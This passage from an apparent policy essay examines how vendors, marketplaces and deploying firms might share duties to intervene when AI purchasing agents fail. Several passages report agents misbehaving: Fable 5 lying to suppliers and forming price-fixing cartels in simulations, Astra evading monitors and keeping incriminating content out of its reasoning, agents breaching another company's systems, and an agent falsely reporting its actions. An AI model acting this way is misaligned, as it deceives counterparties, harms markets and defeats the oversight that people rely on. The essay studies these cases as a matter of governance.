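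Customers cannot always correct a model themselves. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the choice of model affected prices more than the instructions did. A new version can also spread faults as widely as fixes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes simulated businesses in which Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive tactics that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. Fable 5 falsely told one supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that, in other simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A customer could have acquired this behaviour just by upgrading. Anthropic had written in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wanted Claude to avoid deceptive actions, so a vendor's stated aims are weak evidence of how its next model will bargain.

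### Model vendors and agent vendors

The model vendor trains the language model. The agent vendor builds a product around the model, including the harness and tools, and may buy the model from another company. They can do different things while agents are running:

| Intervention | Model vendor | Agent vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Change behaviour | Retrains the model to refuse certain requests or consult a person | Makes the harness reread the spending limit before every order |
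| Monitor | Scans the model's inputs, outputs and reasoning | Tracks tool calls, approvals and failed orders |
| Suspend | Cuts off a customer's access to the model | Pauses one customer's agent or one of its tools |
| Withdraw | Takes a version of the model out of service | Returns customers to an earlier version of the agent |

In the server purchase, the agent vendor could fix the problem most reliably, because the harness controls when the agent looks up its limit. A model that obeys malicious instructions in a supplier's message is mainly the model vendor's problem, although the agent vendor can reduce the damage. A law that placed one duty on "the vendor" would encourage each company to blame the other.

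The chain may also include a cloud provider. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which run the model on their own computers. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally has no access to what customers send or receive there. The exception is "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs Anthropic may keep and review for safety, even if it had promised a customer not to retain data.

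### What vendors do while agents run

Training an agent beforehand can lead it to refuse or ask a question during an interaction. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a model should follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer response. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. A procurement agent might therefore choose a delivery date but ask about an unusual cancellation fee. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an earlier web-browsing agent, describes confirmation prompts before critical actions.

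After agents in an evaluation compromised another company's systems, OpenAI added automatic stops for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that may be unauthorised. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but if a company uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this monitoring covers all external use in which Astra operates tools.

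An automatic stop may protect the customer but cause problems for the counterparty. For example, a supplier that had reserved servers might hear nothing more from the buyer's agent. OpenAI also expects false alarms, including during long-running tasks, and a negotiation lasting several days would be such a task.

This monitor would probably have missed the $16,000 order. The agent thought its limit was $20,000, so its reasoning would have described an authorised purchase. Monitoring is better suited to catching an agent that knowingly exceeds its instructions, but it may miss that agent too. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. In ordinary workplace tests, however, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take damaging actions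 such as unauthorised transactions.

Monitoring also costs money. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. The paper recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, the agent has broad powers or the action is hard to reverse. A vendor following this advice would watch the server order more closely than a request to draft an email.

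Vendors can restrict a customer as well as block a single action. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn customers it suspects of violations, slow or limit their use, or suspend or end their access. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow it to remove a company's agent from ChatGPT at any time without notice. OpenAI also reserves the right to review or remove the outside applications that ChatGPT connects to, but accepts "no obligation" to do so. A vendor duty to intervene would turn some of these permissions into obligations.

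Withdrawing a model is the fastest and bluntest of these measures. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026), because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

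The shutdown was a response to a cybersecurity concern, but it showed how quickly a vendor could stop a faulty model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* points out that the effect on business went well beyond the foreign nationals the order targeted. An agent built on Fable 5 could have lost its model halfway through a negotiation. The repair also affected all users. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Anthropic added new safeguards before the model returned, and some users then complained of worse performance.

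### When both agents use the same model

If both agents in the server purchase used Claude directly from Anthropic, both companies' instructions would pass through Anthropic's computers. Anthropic could then see that the two sides meant different things by "support", but it would first have to work out that requests from two separate accounts belonged to the same negotiation. A shared task number could connect the requests, but only if both agents included it.

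Two copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, just as Lee's Gemini firms all set the same opening price. If the buyer's copy misses the ambiguity in "support", the supplier's copy may well miss it too. A monitor built on the same model could share the weakness, so a vendor would do better to use a different kind of check for such errors.

A vendor that can see both sides' messages faces a conflict between its customers. If its monitor detects that the supplier's agent has invented a rival bidder, warning the buyer would mean using one customer's confidential messages to help another, while staying silent would leave the buyer to act on a false claim generated by the vendor's own model. Even a hint about the buyer's limit or the supplier's lowest price would change the bargain. A model vendor with a large share of the market can't realistically avoid this conflict the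 way a lawyer can, by declining to represent one side, because it would have to turn away every customer that might deal with another.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this conflict. The vendor could stop its model from lying without telling the buyer what the supplier had planned, and it could make both agents define an ambiguous term. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids fraud by any customer, so Anthropic could also suspend a supplier that used its agent to defraud buyers. These steps would apply the same rules to both sides without revealing either side's price.

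### The agent that joins a buyers' cartel

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company may benefit from its AI agent's misconduct. The company tells its purchasing agent to find the lowest price, and the agent agrees with other buyers' agents that none will pay suppliers more than a set amount. The company could face antitrust scrutiny and a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

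In that dispute, the company could reasonably argue that it bought a purchasing tool and never asked for a cartel. The agent vendor could reasonably answer that the company set the goal, kept the savings and could have read the messages. The model vendor might have to explain why its model took part in the scheme. Each buyer would have evidence of the cartel in its own logs but a financial reason not to look. A vendor that served several of the buyers could have the same evidence without sharing directly in the savings, so it is a more promising party to intervene.

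A vendor could also be liable itself. In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains that the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement but does not specify who must make it. In a "hub and spoke" cartel, a central firm agrees with each member separately, and the members never communicate with each other. Hovenkamp considers a firm that sells an AI tool to competing sellers and receives their costs and prices. The law firm CMS warns that British authorities can sanction outsiders who facilitate a cartel.

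These theories apply better to a vendor of purchasing agents for one industry than to a model vendor with millions of unrelated customers. They may also discourage monitoring, because a vendor that learns of a cartel and does nothing may be in a worse legal position than one that never looked.

### What the contracts provide

Vendors' standard terms put most of the responsibility on the customer. OpenAI supplies and deploys its "dots" assistants, yet its terms make subscribers responsible for what dots do and buy, and for providing "oversight appropriate to the task". Subscribers must also monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. Anthropic's consumer terms also make the user responsible for all of Claude's actions.

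Businesses get little more protection unless they negotiate it. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) notes that suppliers usually provide software "as is", and that a customer may bear the whole loss even if it configured its agent correctly. Reworked reports that the major AI providers typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. If the server buyer paid $3,000 a year for its agent, it could recover at most half of the $6,000 above its limit under such a cap, even if the vendor was at fault. For products still in testing, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is lower.

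Some contracts also require the customer to protect the vendor. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause requiring business customers to defend Anthropic against outside claims over use that violates its policies, which prohibit illegal activity. A buyer whose agent joined a cartel might therefore have to pay Anthropic's costs if the suppliers sued both companies. ConductAtlas also quotes OpenAI's exclusion of liability for third-party services, which could include the counterparty's agent. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes the software company Docker, which disclaims liability for an agent's actions whether or not they were "authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable".

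These terms bind only the companies that agree to them. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports advice from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators. Courts may also scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. One US court allowed job applicants' discrimination claims to proceed against the software company Workday, on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The ruling showed that a vendor may have to defend itself in court alongside its customers, though it did not establish that Workday was liable. Mohanty's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), which drew on interviews with experts at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found no settled way to divide liability among the companies behind an agent.

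Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the vendor could run the agent and sell the work it performs, instead of licensing the software. The server buyer would pay for completed purchases, and the contract could require the vendor to check the current limit before each one. The vendor would then also be the deploying organisation, so there would be no dispute over which of the two should have stopped the order.

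### What the EU requires of vendors

The European Union's AI Act imposes continuing duties on vendors, which it calls providers. PYMNTS notes that the Act holds particular companies in the supply chain accountable, however autonomous the system is.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models and to inform companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure, and track and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

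The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to a duty to intervene. Providers must design these systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. They must also monitor them after sale and correct, disable or recall any that break the rules. The 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

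An agent that buys servers is not on the list, so these duties will not cover it even after the delay. The duty to report serious incidents covers harms such as deaths, serious property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure, but not a $6,000 overspend. The Act does not require either kind of vendor to stop the server purchase.

### A vendor knows too little about the deal

A $16,000 order that is routine for one company may ruin another. The model vendor doesn't know what the buyer needs, whether a manager approved the price by phone, or whether the servers are worth the money. If it had to stop every questionable deal, it would also block many good ones.

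Supporters can reply that a vendor only needs to judge its own product. The vendor can check whether its agent read the current limit, asked about an ambiguous term or obeyed an instruction from the other side. The agent vendor can build in most of these checks because it knows what each tool does. When the model vendor sees a warning sign but lacks the context to interpret it, the agent can ask a person at the deploying organisation.

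This answers the objection when the software is faulty, but not when a customer gets a worse deal in a fair negotiation. In Project Deal, neither model malfunctioned when Haiku did worse than Opus, and Anthropic sells both. Warning the customer about the mismatch might help them, but it would also promote the more expensive model.

### Nobody supervises a downloaded model

Some vendors publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. Once a company runs a copy on its own computers, the vendor cannot monitor, suspend or withdraw it. The company can also retrain the copy so that it stops refusing requests. If the law put duties only on vendors that keep control of their models, users who disliked the supervision could switch to downloaded models.

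Part of the duty could pass to whoever takes over the vendor's role. A business that rents out computers running an open-weight model could monitor its customers' use, and a company that sells an agent built on the model could update the harness. The original vendor would still be responsible for testing the model before release and warning users about faults it found later. Counterparties could also refuse large deals with agents that no identifiable company supports. But if someone runs a modified model at home, there may be no vendor left to intervene.

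### Monitoring gives vendors power and information

A vendor that tried to detect failures between companies would collect more of their secrets. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and acknowledged that this carried "real costs" with customers. A vendor that stored negotiations could learn what thousands of buyers were willing to pay. Gal (2025) warns in *Fueling Concentration* that agents already combine the bargaining power of many buyers and sellers, and that this could tip the market towards a few providers. A monitoring duty that only the largest vendors could afford would make that more likely.

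Vendors could reduce the risk by scanning messages automatically, deleting most of them quickly and keeping safety staff apart from sales staff. Outside auditors could check that they did so. These measures would protect information, but they would do less to limit vendors' power to shut agents down, which governments can also use. The US order of June 2026 gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic obeyed, but argued that governments should block unsafe models only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Vendors could follow similar rules for their own shutdowns by publishing the grounds, giving notice where the danger allows it and offering a right of appeal. Even with such rules, a few companies could halt the agents on both sides of thousands of deals at once.

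## The case for dividing the duties by common rules

If the law made only deploying organisations, only marketplaces or only vendors intervene, nobody would be responsible for some failures, because each controls only part of a deal. For example, neither company can see both meanings of "three years' support", and one seller's records may not show that sellers' agents are keeping prices high. Supporters of common rules would therefore split intervention into separate duties and give each to whoever can carry it out. A contract among the participants or a statute would set out these duties before anything goes wrong.

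The parties need to know the division of duties in advance because agents act quickly. If the marketplace and the supplier both suspect that the $16,000 server order is a mistake, but neither knows whether it may hold the order, the sale will probably go through while they find out. Knowing the division also lets companies price and insure their risks. And because the same checks apply to everyone, a careful company doesn't lose business to a rival that skips them.

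### Why general law does not settle the division

Courts can already deal with simple cases. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision rejecting the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that an agent's unpredictability is a poor defence. Negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens. Published incidents have already shown that agents can exceed their instructions and do irreversible damage.

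The law is less clear when several companies' agents work in a chain. In a post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan describes an agent from Company X that hands work to an agent from Company Y, which calls an agent from Company Z. Suppose the server buyer uses X's agent to coordinate its purchases. X's agent asks Y's to obtain a server for less than $10,000. Y's agent finds one, takes $8,000 to be the total price, and passes that figure to Z's agent, which places orders. Z's agent takes it to be the price per machine and, because the supplier sells that model only in pairs, orders two for $16,000. Nobody at the buying company chose Y or Z, and each agent worked as its developer intended.

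Three legal doctrines might apply to this chain, but each has gaps.

**Component parts.** In American product liability law, a part's supplier is generally not liable for harm from the finished product unless the part was defective or the supplier played a substantial role in fitting it into a defective design. The company that assembles the product is responsible for the whole. Y and Z could each argue that its agent worked properly and that it had no say in the combination. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes fixed parts that somebody chose beforehand. A court would have to decide whether X "assembled" a product when its agent selected the parts during the job. It could reasonably decide that X did, because X built the software that selected them, although X had no chance to test that combination. Product liability generally covers only injury and property damage, so the buyer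 would probably have to recover a purely financial loss under its contracts.

**An employer's liability.** Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Srinivasan argues that the rule requires a principal to have authorised the agent's specific actions, and that this chain of authority breaks when agents delegate to other companies' agents. This requirement is too strict, since an employer can be liable even for an act it had forbidden. A bigger difficulty is that Y and Z are independent businesses, and a company is usually not liable for its contractors' wrongs. A court would also have to treat software like an employee. Even then, the rule would help only outsiders. If the chain of agents had sent the supplier a malicious instruction, the supplier might have a claim against the buyer, but the buyer would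 gain no claim for its own loss.

When several wrongdoers contribute to a single harm, the law may hold them jointly liable, which lets the injured party collect the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others. But the injured party must first show that each company was at fault and helped cause the harm. Srinivasan considers this nearly impossible without a record of the instructions and data that passed between the agents, which most systems do not provide. A statute such as California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, does not determine which of the three companies is responsible either.

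Better records would show where the $8,000 changed from a total to a unit price, but Y and Z could still dispute which reading was correct. A common rule that every price must state the quantity it covers would make the error less likely, and would identify the company at fault if it still happened. General law can determine who pays after a loss, but it gives the companies little guidance on which of them should have paused the order.

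### Dividing the controls for the server purchase

The agreement and infrastructure layers in Reid and colleagues' framework, together with each deploying organisation's own controls, offer a way to divide the work. For the original server purchase, the division might look like this:

| Task | Deploying organisations | Participants' agreement | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check authority | The buyer keeps its limit up to date, and its agent rereads it before committing | An order above the limit in force at acceptance does not bind the buyer | The marketplace asks the buyer's system whether it authorises the price |
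| Settle the terms | Both agents ask about unclear terms | "Support" includes an engineer's visit unless the order says otherwise | The order form has a field for the type of support |
| Allow time to spot a mistake | A purchasing manager reviews new orders every day | Either side may withdraw within one day | The marketplace holds the order for that day |
| Undo the deal | The supplier stops shipment after a valid cancellation | The contract sets the cancellation fee and the dispute procedure | The marketplace keeps the payment in escrow until the deadline for complaints |
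| Establish what happened | Each company keeps its agent's log | Both companies must produce relevant records in a dispute | The marketplace records the time of each offer and acceptance |
| Warn others | The buyer reports that its agent missed the correction | Participants must report such faults within a fixed time | The marketplace passes the report to other companies at risk |

Most of these controls work only together. Holding an order for a day achieves nothing if the contract gives the buyer no right to withdraw, or if nobody at the buying company reviews it. The right to withdraw helps little if the supplier can ship the servers within an hour. A duty on the buyer alone or the marketplace alone would provide only part of the control.

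The agreement also has to prevent companies from abusing the limit to escape purchases they regret. If an order above the limit did not bind the buyer, a company could lower its limit after a purchase and claim that its agent had lacked authority. The rule in the table therefore refers to the limit in force at acceptance, and the marketplace's record would contain the buyer's system's response at that moment.

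Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk they study, and describe the gap when no existing party could. But they make no policy recommendations. Their framework describes what each party can do, so a legislator would need further arguments for requiring a party to do it. They also exclude failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so the framework offers little evidence on how well an agreement would work if a company wanted to cheat.

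### Logging, identity and rules for sharing the loss

Srinivasan wants policymakers to act before accidents force courts to improvise, and makes three proposals:

1. Regulators should require a log entry at every handoff between agents. The entry would record which agent acted, the instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it.
2. Each agent should have a standard, verifiable identity that connects it to its developer.
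3. Legislators should set explicit rules for dividing liability when agents from several developers combine without a person's direct authorisation.

Some of the technical groundwork for the logs and identities exists. OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes common conventions for monitoring software, has covered agents' actions and tool calls. NIST has published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents. Srinivasan argues that a legal requirement to use such tools is missing.

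An agent's identity record would have to name the deploying organisation as well as the developer, because a developer might supply the same agent to hundreds of companies with different limits. In the original server purchase, where the problem began with the buyer's wrong figure, the developer's name alone would not be enough.

Srinivasan suggests three possible liability rules without choosing among them. Suppose the buyer in the chain loses the $6,000 above its limit, and a court finds X 50% at fault, Y 30% and Z 20%. If Z is bankrupt, the rule determines who bears Z's $1,200 share. Under joint and several liability, the buyer could collect the full $6,000 from X or Y. Under proportional fault, it could collect $3,000 from X and $1,800 from Y, and would lose the rest.

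The other option is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. The buyer would not have to work out each company's share before making a claim. X would be responsible unless it could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that Z's agent had ignored a clear instruction to order one server. This would give X a strong reason to keep good logs and to stop its agent from using partners that don't.

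Blycha and colleagues discuss strict liability, a harsher rule that would apply even if the responsible company had taken reasonable care. They consider it an open question whether the law should impose this on whoever is responsible for a coordinating agent, and warn that companies might avoid using agents without a practical way to manage and insure the liability. A rebuttable presumption is milder, but a small developer might still struggle to bear the risk for every agent its product could select.

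The presumption also fits some transactions better than others. In the chain, all three agents work on the buyer's task and one coordinates the others. In the original server purchase, the supplier's agent bargains against the buyer's agent. If the two misunderstand each other, there may be no coordinating agent whose developer could be presumed responsible. Handoff logs would still help explain the misunderstanding, but the companies would need a separate rule for sharing the loss.

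### The EU's proposed rules for consumers' agents

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (11 November 2026) would write some duties for agents into law. It would replace 27 national versions of the EU's law on unfair commercial practices with a single regulation and add new rules for digital markets.

Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by lawyers at William Fry, explains the proposed Article 26. It would apply to businesses that offer consumers software capable of concluding contracts for them. That includes a shop's own assistant as well as an independent agent that buys from many shops. When consumers first used the agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

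- They confirm every contract.
- They confirm only contracts that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price.
- They let the agent conclude contracts without confirmation.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. If they chose confirmation, the agent would have to show them key information before they committed. The company offering the agent would therefore have to build in this confirmation step, and the consumer would decide when to use it.

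Another rule would require the agent, whatever the consumer had chosen, to disclose when the company offering it was paid for proposing a contract or had a conflict of interest with the merchant, and to get the consumer's confirmation. Legal 500 notes that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone within its mandate, while one funded by commissions would have to stop each time it proposed a contract involving such a conflict. A company that profits from completed sales has a reason to avoid these pauses, so the rule requires them instead of leaving the decision to the company.

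Article 26 would not cover the server purchase, since both parties are businesses. It also excludes financial services. Its duties mainly concern the consumer and the company that offers the agent. Article 27 would relax some information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), from a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, adds that national law would still determine whether a contract was valid. A consumer whose agent misread an offer could therefore have a clear record of the chosen setting and still be unsure who should bear the loss.

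The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council can change it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force. The Commission could investigate certain large cross-border infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), an early assessment, left open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they use AI agents.

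### The UK Treasury's consultation on payments

The British government is considering whether its payment rules need to change for agents. Chargeflow explains that a payment is authorised under current UK law if the payer consented in the way agreed with the payment provider. Someone else may start the payment for the payer, so an agent does not have to be the legal payer. It can be difficult to determine whether a particular purchase fell within the customer's consent.

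Whether a payment was authorised can decide who bears the loss. Payment providers usually bear the cost of unauthorised payments, unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If a customer told an agent to spend up to £200 and later lowered the limit to £100, a payment of £160 could be treated as authorised or unauthorised. A rule could settle such cases in advance by stating which limit counts and how the customer must communicate a change.

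On 14 July 2026 the Treasury opened a consultation on whether the rules on consent, checks and liability should change for payments made by AI agents. It closed the consultation on 6 October and had not published a response by 16 November.

### Competing standards

Common rules are less useful if companies implement them in incompatible ways. For example, a buyer might withdraw its agent's authority in one format while the supplier's software checks only another. Chargeflow lists several overlapping systems for purchases by AI agents. Stripe and OpenAI maintain the Agentic Commerce Protocol, while Google, Shopify and others developed the Universal Commerce Protocol. Visa and Mastercard have their own programmes, and EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, published a draft framework in September 2026.

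Companies also appear to be converging on common standards. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the technical council of the Universal Commerce Protocol in April 2026. Google donated its AP2 payment protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, and Mastercard is contributing Verifiable Intent there. But broad membership does not guarantee that every product will support the same features, and large companies could favour standards that suit their own services.

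A statute could specify the result and let industry groups choose the format in which systems communicate. For example, it could require a supplier to be able to check, before accepting an order, whether the buyer has withdrawn its agent's authority. Such a law would also be easier to keep up to date. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last, so a law that prescribed one of them might soon require a check that no longer worked. However, a small supplier would find it harder to tell whether it had met a general requirement than whether it had followed a detailed checklist.

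### Compliance on paper

A company can follow a rule without achieving its purpose. The marketplace could hold every server order for a day but send the notice to an address that nobody at the buying company checks. Under Article 26, a consumer eager to try a new shopping assistant might choose full autonomy on the first screen and never look at the setting again. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticises the proposed Act more generally for leaving too much responsibility with users. Its author advises European Digital Rights, a group that campaigns for rights online.

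Broader prohibitions can close some of these gaps. Article 10 of the proposal would forbid online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A provider that offered all three settings but designed the screen to push people towards full autonomy might satisfy the wording of Article 26 and still break Article 10. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that a breach of any of the new digital fairness duties would count as an unfair practice in itself, so an authority would not need to prove unfairness separately.

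In transactions between businesses, the participants could agree to test their controls. The marketplace might occasionally send the buyer's system a simulated order above its limit to see whether the system rejected it, and measure how often managers responded to notices during the one-day hold. Such tests would reveal more than a signed policy or a log entry of a check, but they would miss a company that behaved well only when it recognised a test.

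### Companies in different countries

A server buyer in Germany may deal with a supplier in India through a marketplace in the United States. A law in one of these countries may not bind all three companies, and even when it does, a court may struggle to collect money from a company with no local assets. The European Commission notes that the EU's rules on unfair practices apply to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, including traders established elsewhere. These rules offer no equivalent protection to a business buying servers.

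Contracts can apply across borders more easily. The marketplace could require every participant to accept the same duties and to settle disputes by arbitration. Most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention. But arbitration could cost more than the $6,000 at stake, so small deals would need a cheaper remedy, such as holding payment in escrow or requiring a deposit from the supplier. A contract also cannot override a country's mandatory laws, so the marketplace would have to adapt its rules where they conflicted with those laws.

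### Shared duties without a leader

When several companies have to watch for the same danger, each may assume that another is handling it. Suppose the connection between the marketplace and the buyer's spending system fails on the day of the server order. The buyer expects the marketplace to stop any order it cannot check. The marketplace expects the buyer's agent to have read the limit, and the supplier assumes that both checks took place. The order goes through even though all three companies had a duty to prevent it.

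Common rules usually have the advantage of drawing on what each party can do, but this then becomes a weakness. Srinivasan describes a similar problem with the EU AI Act. When an agent calls another provider's tool during a task, responsibility spreads across model providers, system providers, deployers and tool providers, and none of them can see the whole chain of decisions.

Well-drafted rules would name one party for each duty and state what happens if a control fails. For the server purchase, the rules could require the marketplace to hold any order whose limit it could not check. The marketplace could not then excuse itself by pointing to the buyer's separate duty to check. The rules could also let any of the three companies pause the order, but let only an authorised person at the buyer approve it again.

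Assigning the task of intervening is harder when no participant is suited to it. Competing sellers, for example, could not safely address high prices by appointing one of themselves to collect and compare everyone's prices, because sharing that information could itself break competition law. Someone outside the agreement would have to handle failures that benefit everyone in it. A statute could give the task to a competition authority, or require the marketplace to supply one with price data.

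### Voluntary standards on the open web

On the open web, no common contract binds the two agents, so shared rules would have to be voluntary, "polycentric" standards. For example, a server supplier could publish a signed statement that its agent logs every offer and accepts cancellations within one day. The buyer's agent would check the statement and refuse to place large orders with suppliers that lacked one. Nobody would need to run the whole system, and suppliers would have a commercial reason to join.

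Buyers would also need a way to check that the supplier kept its promise. Independent auditors could test suppliers' agents, and a shared register could record failed tests and broken promises. Blycha and colleagues propose a stronger register, run independently, that would connect every AI system to an identified legal person. Software would also evaluate the machine-readable legal terms that applied to a system before it acted. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, but acknowledge that participants outside the framework limit its reach. They also list testing with real data among the open questions.

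Voluntary standards are weakest against companies that gain from ignoring them. A fraudulent supplier can stay out and charge less, and a buyer in a hurry may accept the risk. Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Governments might then have to make a standard compulsory for certain transactions, such as purchases above a fixed value.

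A standard can have legal force even before that. In American negligence cases, courts may treat industry custom as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although following the custom does not guarantee a successful defence. If most suppliers held large orders for a day, a supplier that shipped one immediately might have to explain why it did not wait.

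## Whether anyone can see the danger in time

A party cannot fulfil a duty to intervene if it cannot observe the failure. The four proposals differ on who can. Supporters of a duty on deploying organisations point out that only the buyer knows what it authorised. Supporters of a platform duty reply that only the marketplace deals with both sides. A vendor can compare thousands of runs of the same agent. Supporters of common rules assume that no party sees enough alone.

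### Three logs of one purchase

Suppose the buyer's agent read its $20,000 limit on Monday, someone corrected the limit on Wednesday, and the agent agreed to pay $16,000 on Thursday. Each company would have a different record of the deal:

| Records | What they contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's | Monday's lookup, Wednesday's correction to $10,000, the messages and Thursday's acceptance | The supplier's instructions, its lowest price and the stock it set aside |
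| Supplier's | The buyer's login, the messages, the acceptance and the stock reservation | Both versions of the limit, and the buyer's reasons for accepting |
| Marketplace's | The two accounts, the time of each offer and the final price | Both versions of the limit, and both companies' instructions |

Only the buyer had the facts that revealed the danger, and it had them a day before the deal. The old limit was in its agent's log, and the corrected one was in its identity and access management system. A program that compared the two whenever a limit changed would have raised an alarm on Wednesday. The supplier and the marketplace could not have found anything wrong in their own records.

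The misunderstanding over "three years' support" is harder to detect. All three logs would contain the same phrase, so combining them would only make everyone appear to agree. The mismatch is in the two companies' instructions. Neither company would show its instructions to the other, because they may also reveal how far it is willing to bargain. A neutral auditor could read both sets, but nobody would have a reason to call one until a server broke down.

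A malicious instruction can spread between companies that have never dealt with each other. If a supplier's agent picked it up from one customer and passed it to another a month later, the second customer's log would begin with the supplier's message. Finding the source would require records from the supplier and the first customer, and perhaps from others before them.

### What joining the records requires

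An investigator first has to establish which log entries belong to the same deal and in what sequence events happened. A shared transaction number identifies the matching entries, but the sequence depends on the companies' clocks. Suppose the buyer's log records the correction at 14:00 and the marketplace's log records the acceptance at 13:58. If the buyer's clock is three minutes fast and the marketplace's is accurate, the correction came first, at 13:57. If the contract applies the limit in force at acceptance, the clock error determines whether the order binds the buyer.

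The entries also have to be traceable to a principal. Agent protocols can authenticate an account or a key, but an investigator needs to know which company was behind it and what that company had authorised.

Signed records help when one side disputes what the other sent. If the supplier's agent signs each offer, the buyer can show that someone with the supplier's key approved that exact text. The buyer's agent can sign a receipt, so neither company can erase an offer by deleting its own copy.

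A signature does not show that a statement is true or that the log is complete. Ash, the laboratory agent that wrongly reported destroying an email, could have signed its report, and the report would still have been false. Anyone with a stolen key can also produce a valid signature, and a company can sign an entry with a false date. An independent timestamp would show that the entry existed by a certain time.

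The counterparty has no record of events inside the buyer's company, such as the limit lookup. Tamper-evident storage, such as the hashed log that Ng and colleagues propose, can protect the buyer's own record of them. But the buyer could still omit an event or invent one before sending the latest hash to the marketplace.

Tags can show where data came from. If the harness labelled the $20,000 figure "identity system, Monday", it could reject that limit on Thursday because it was three days old. It could also label text from the supplier and stop that text from authorising a purchase. Tags are less reliable for explaining a model's decision, because the model processes all the text it receives together. A tag can show that a supplier's message was available when the agent chose, but not that the message caused the choice. The tag may also disappear when an agent summarises the message for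 another company.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had to combine their records to trace an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July describes how the company detected the intrusion, largely with its own AI. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its description of the model as "still not known".

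According to OpenAI's technical report, the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research systems. The activity at first seemed unrelated to the intrusion.

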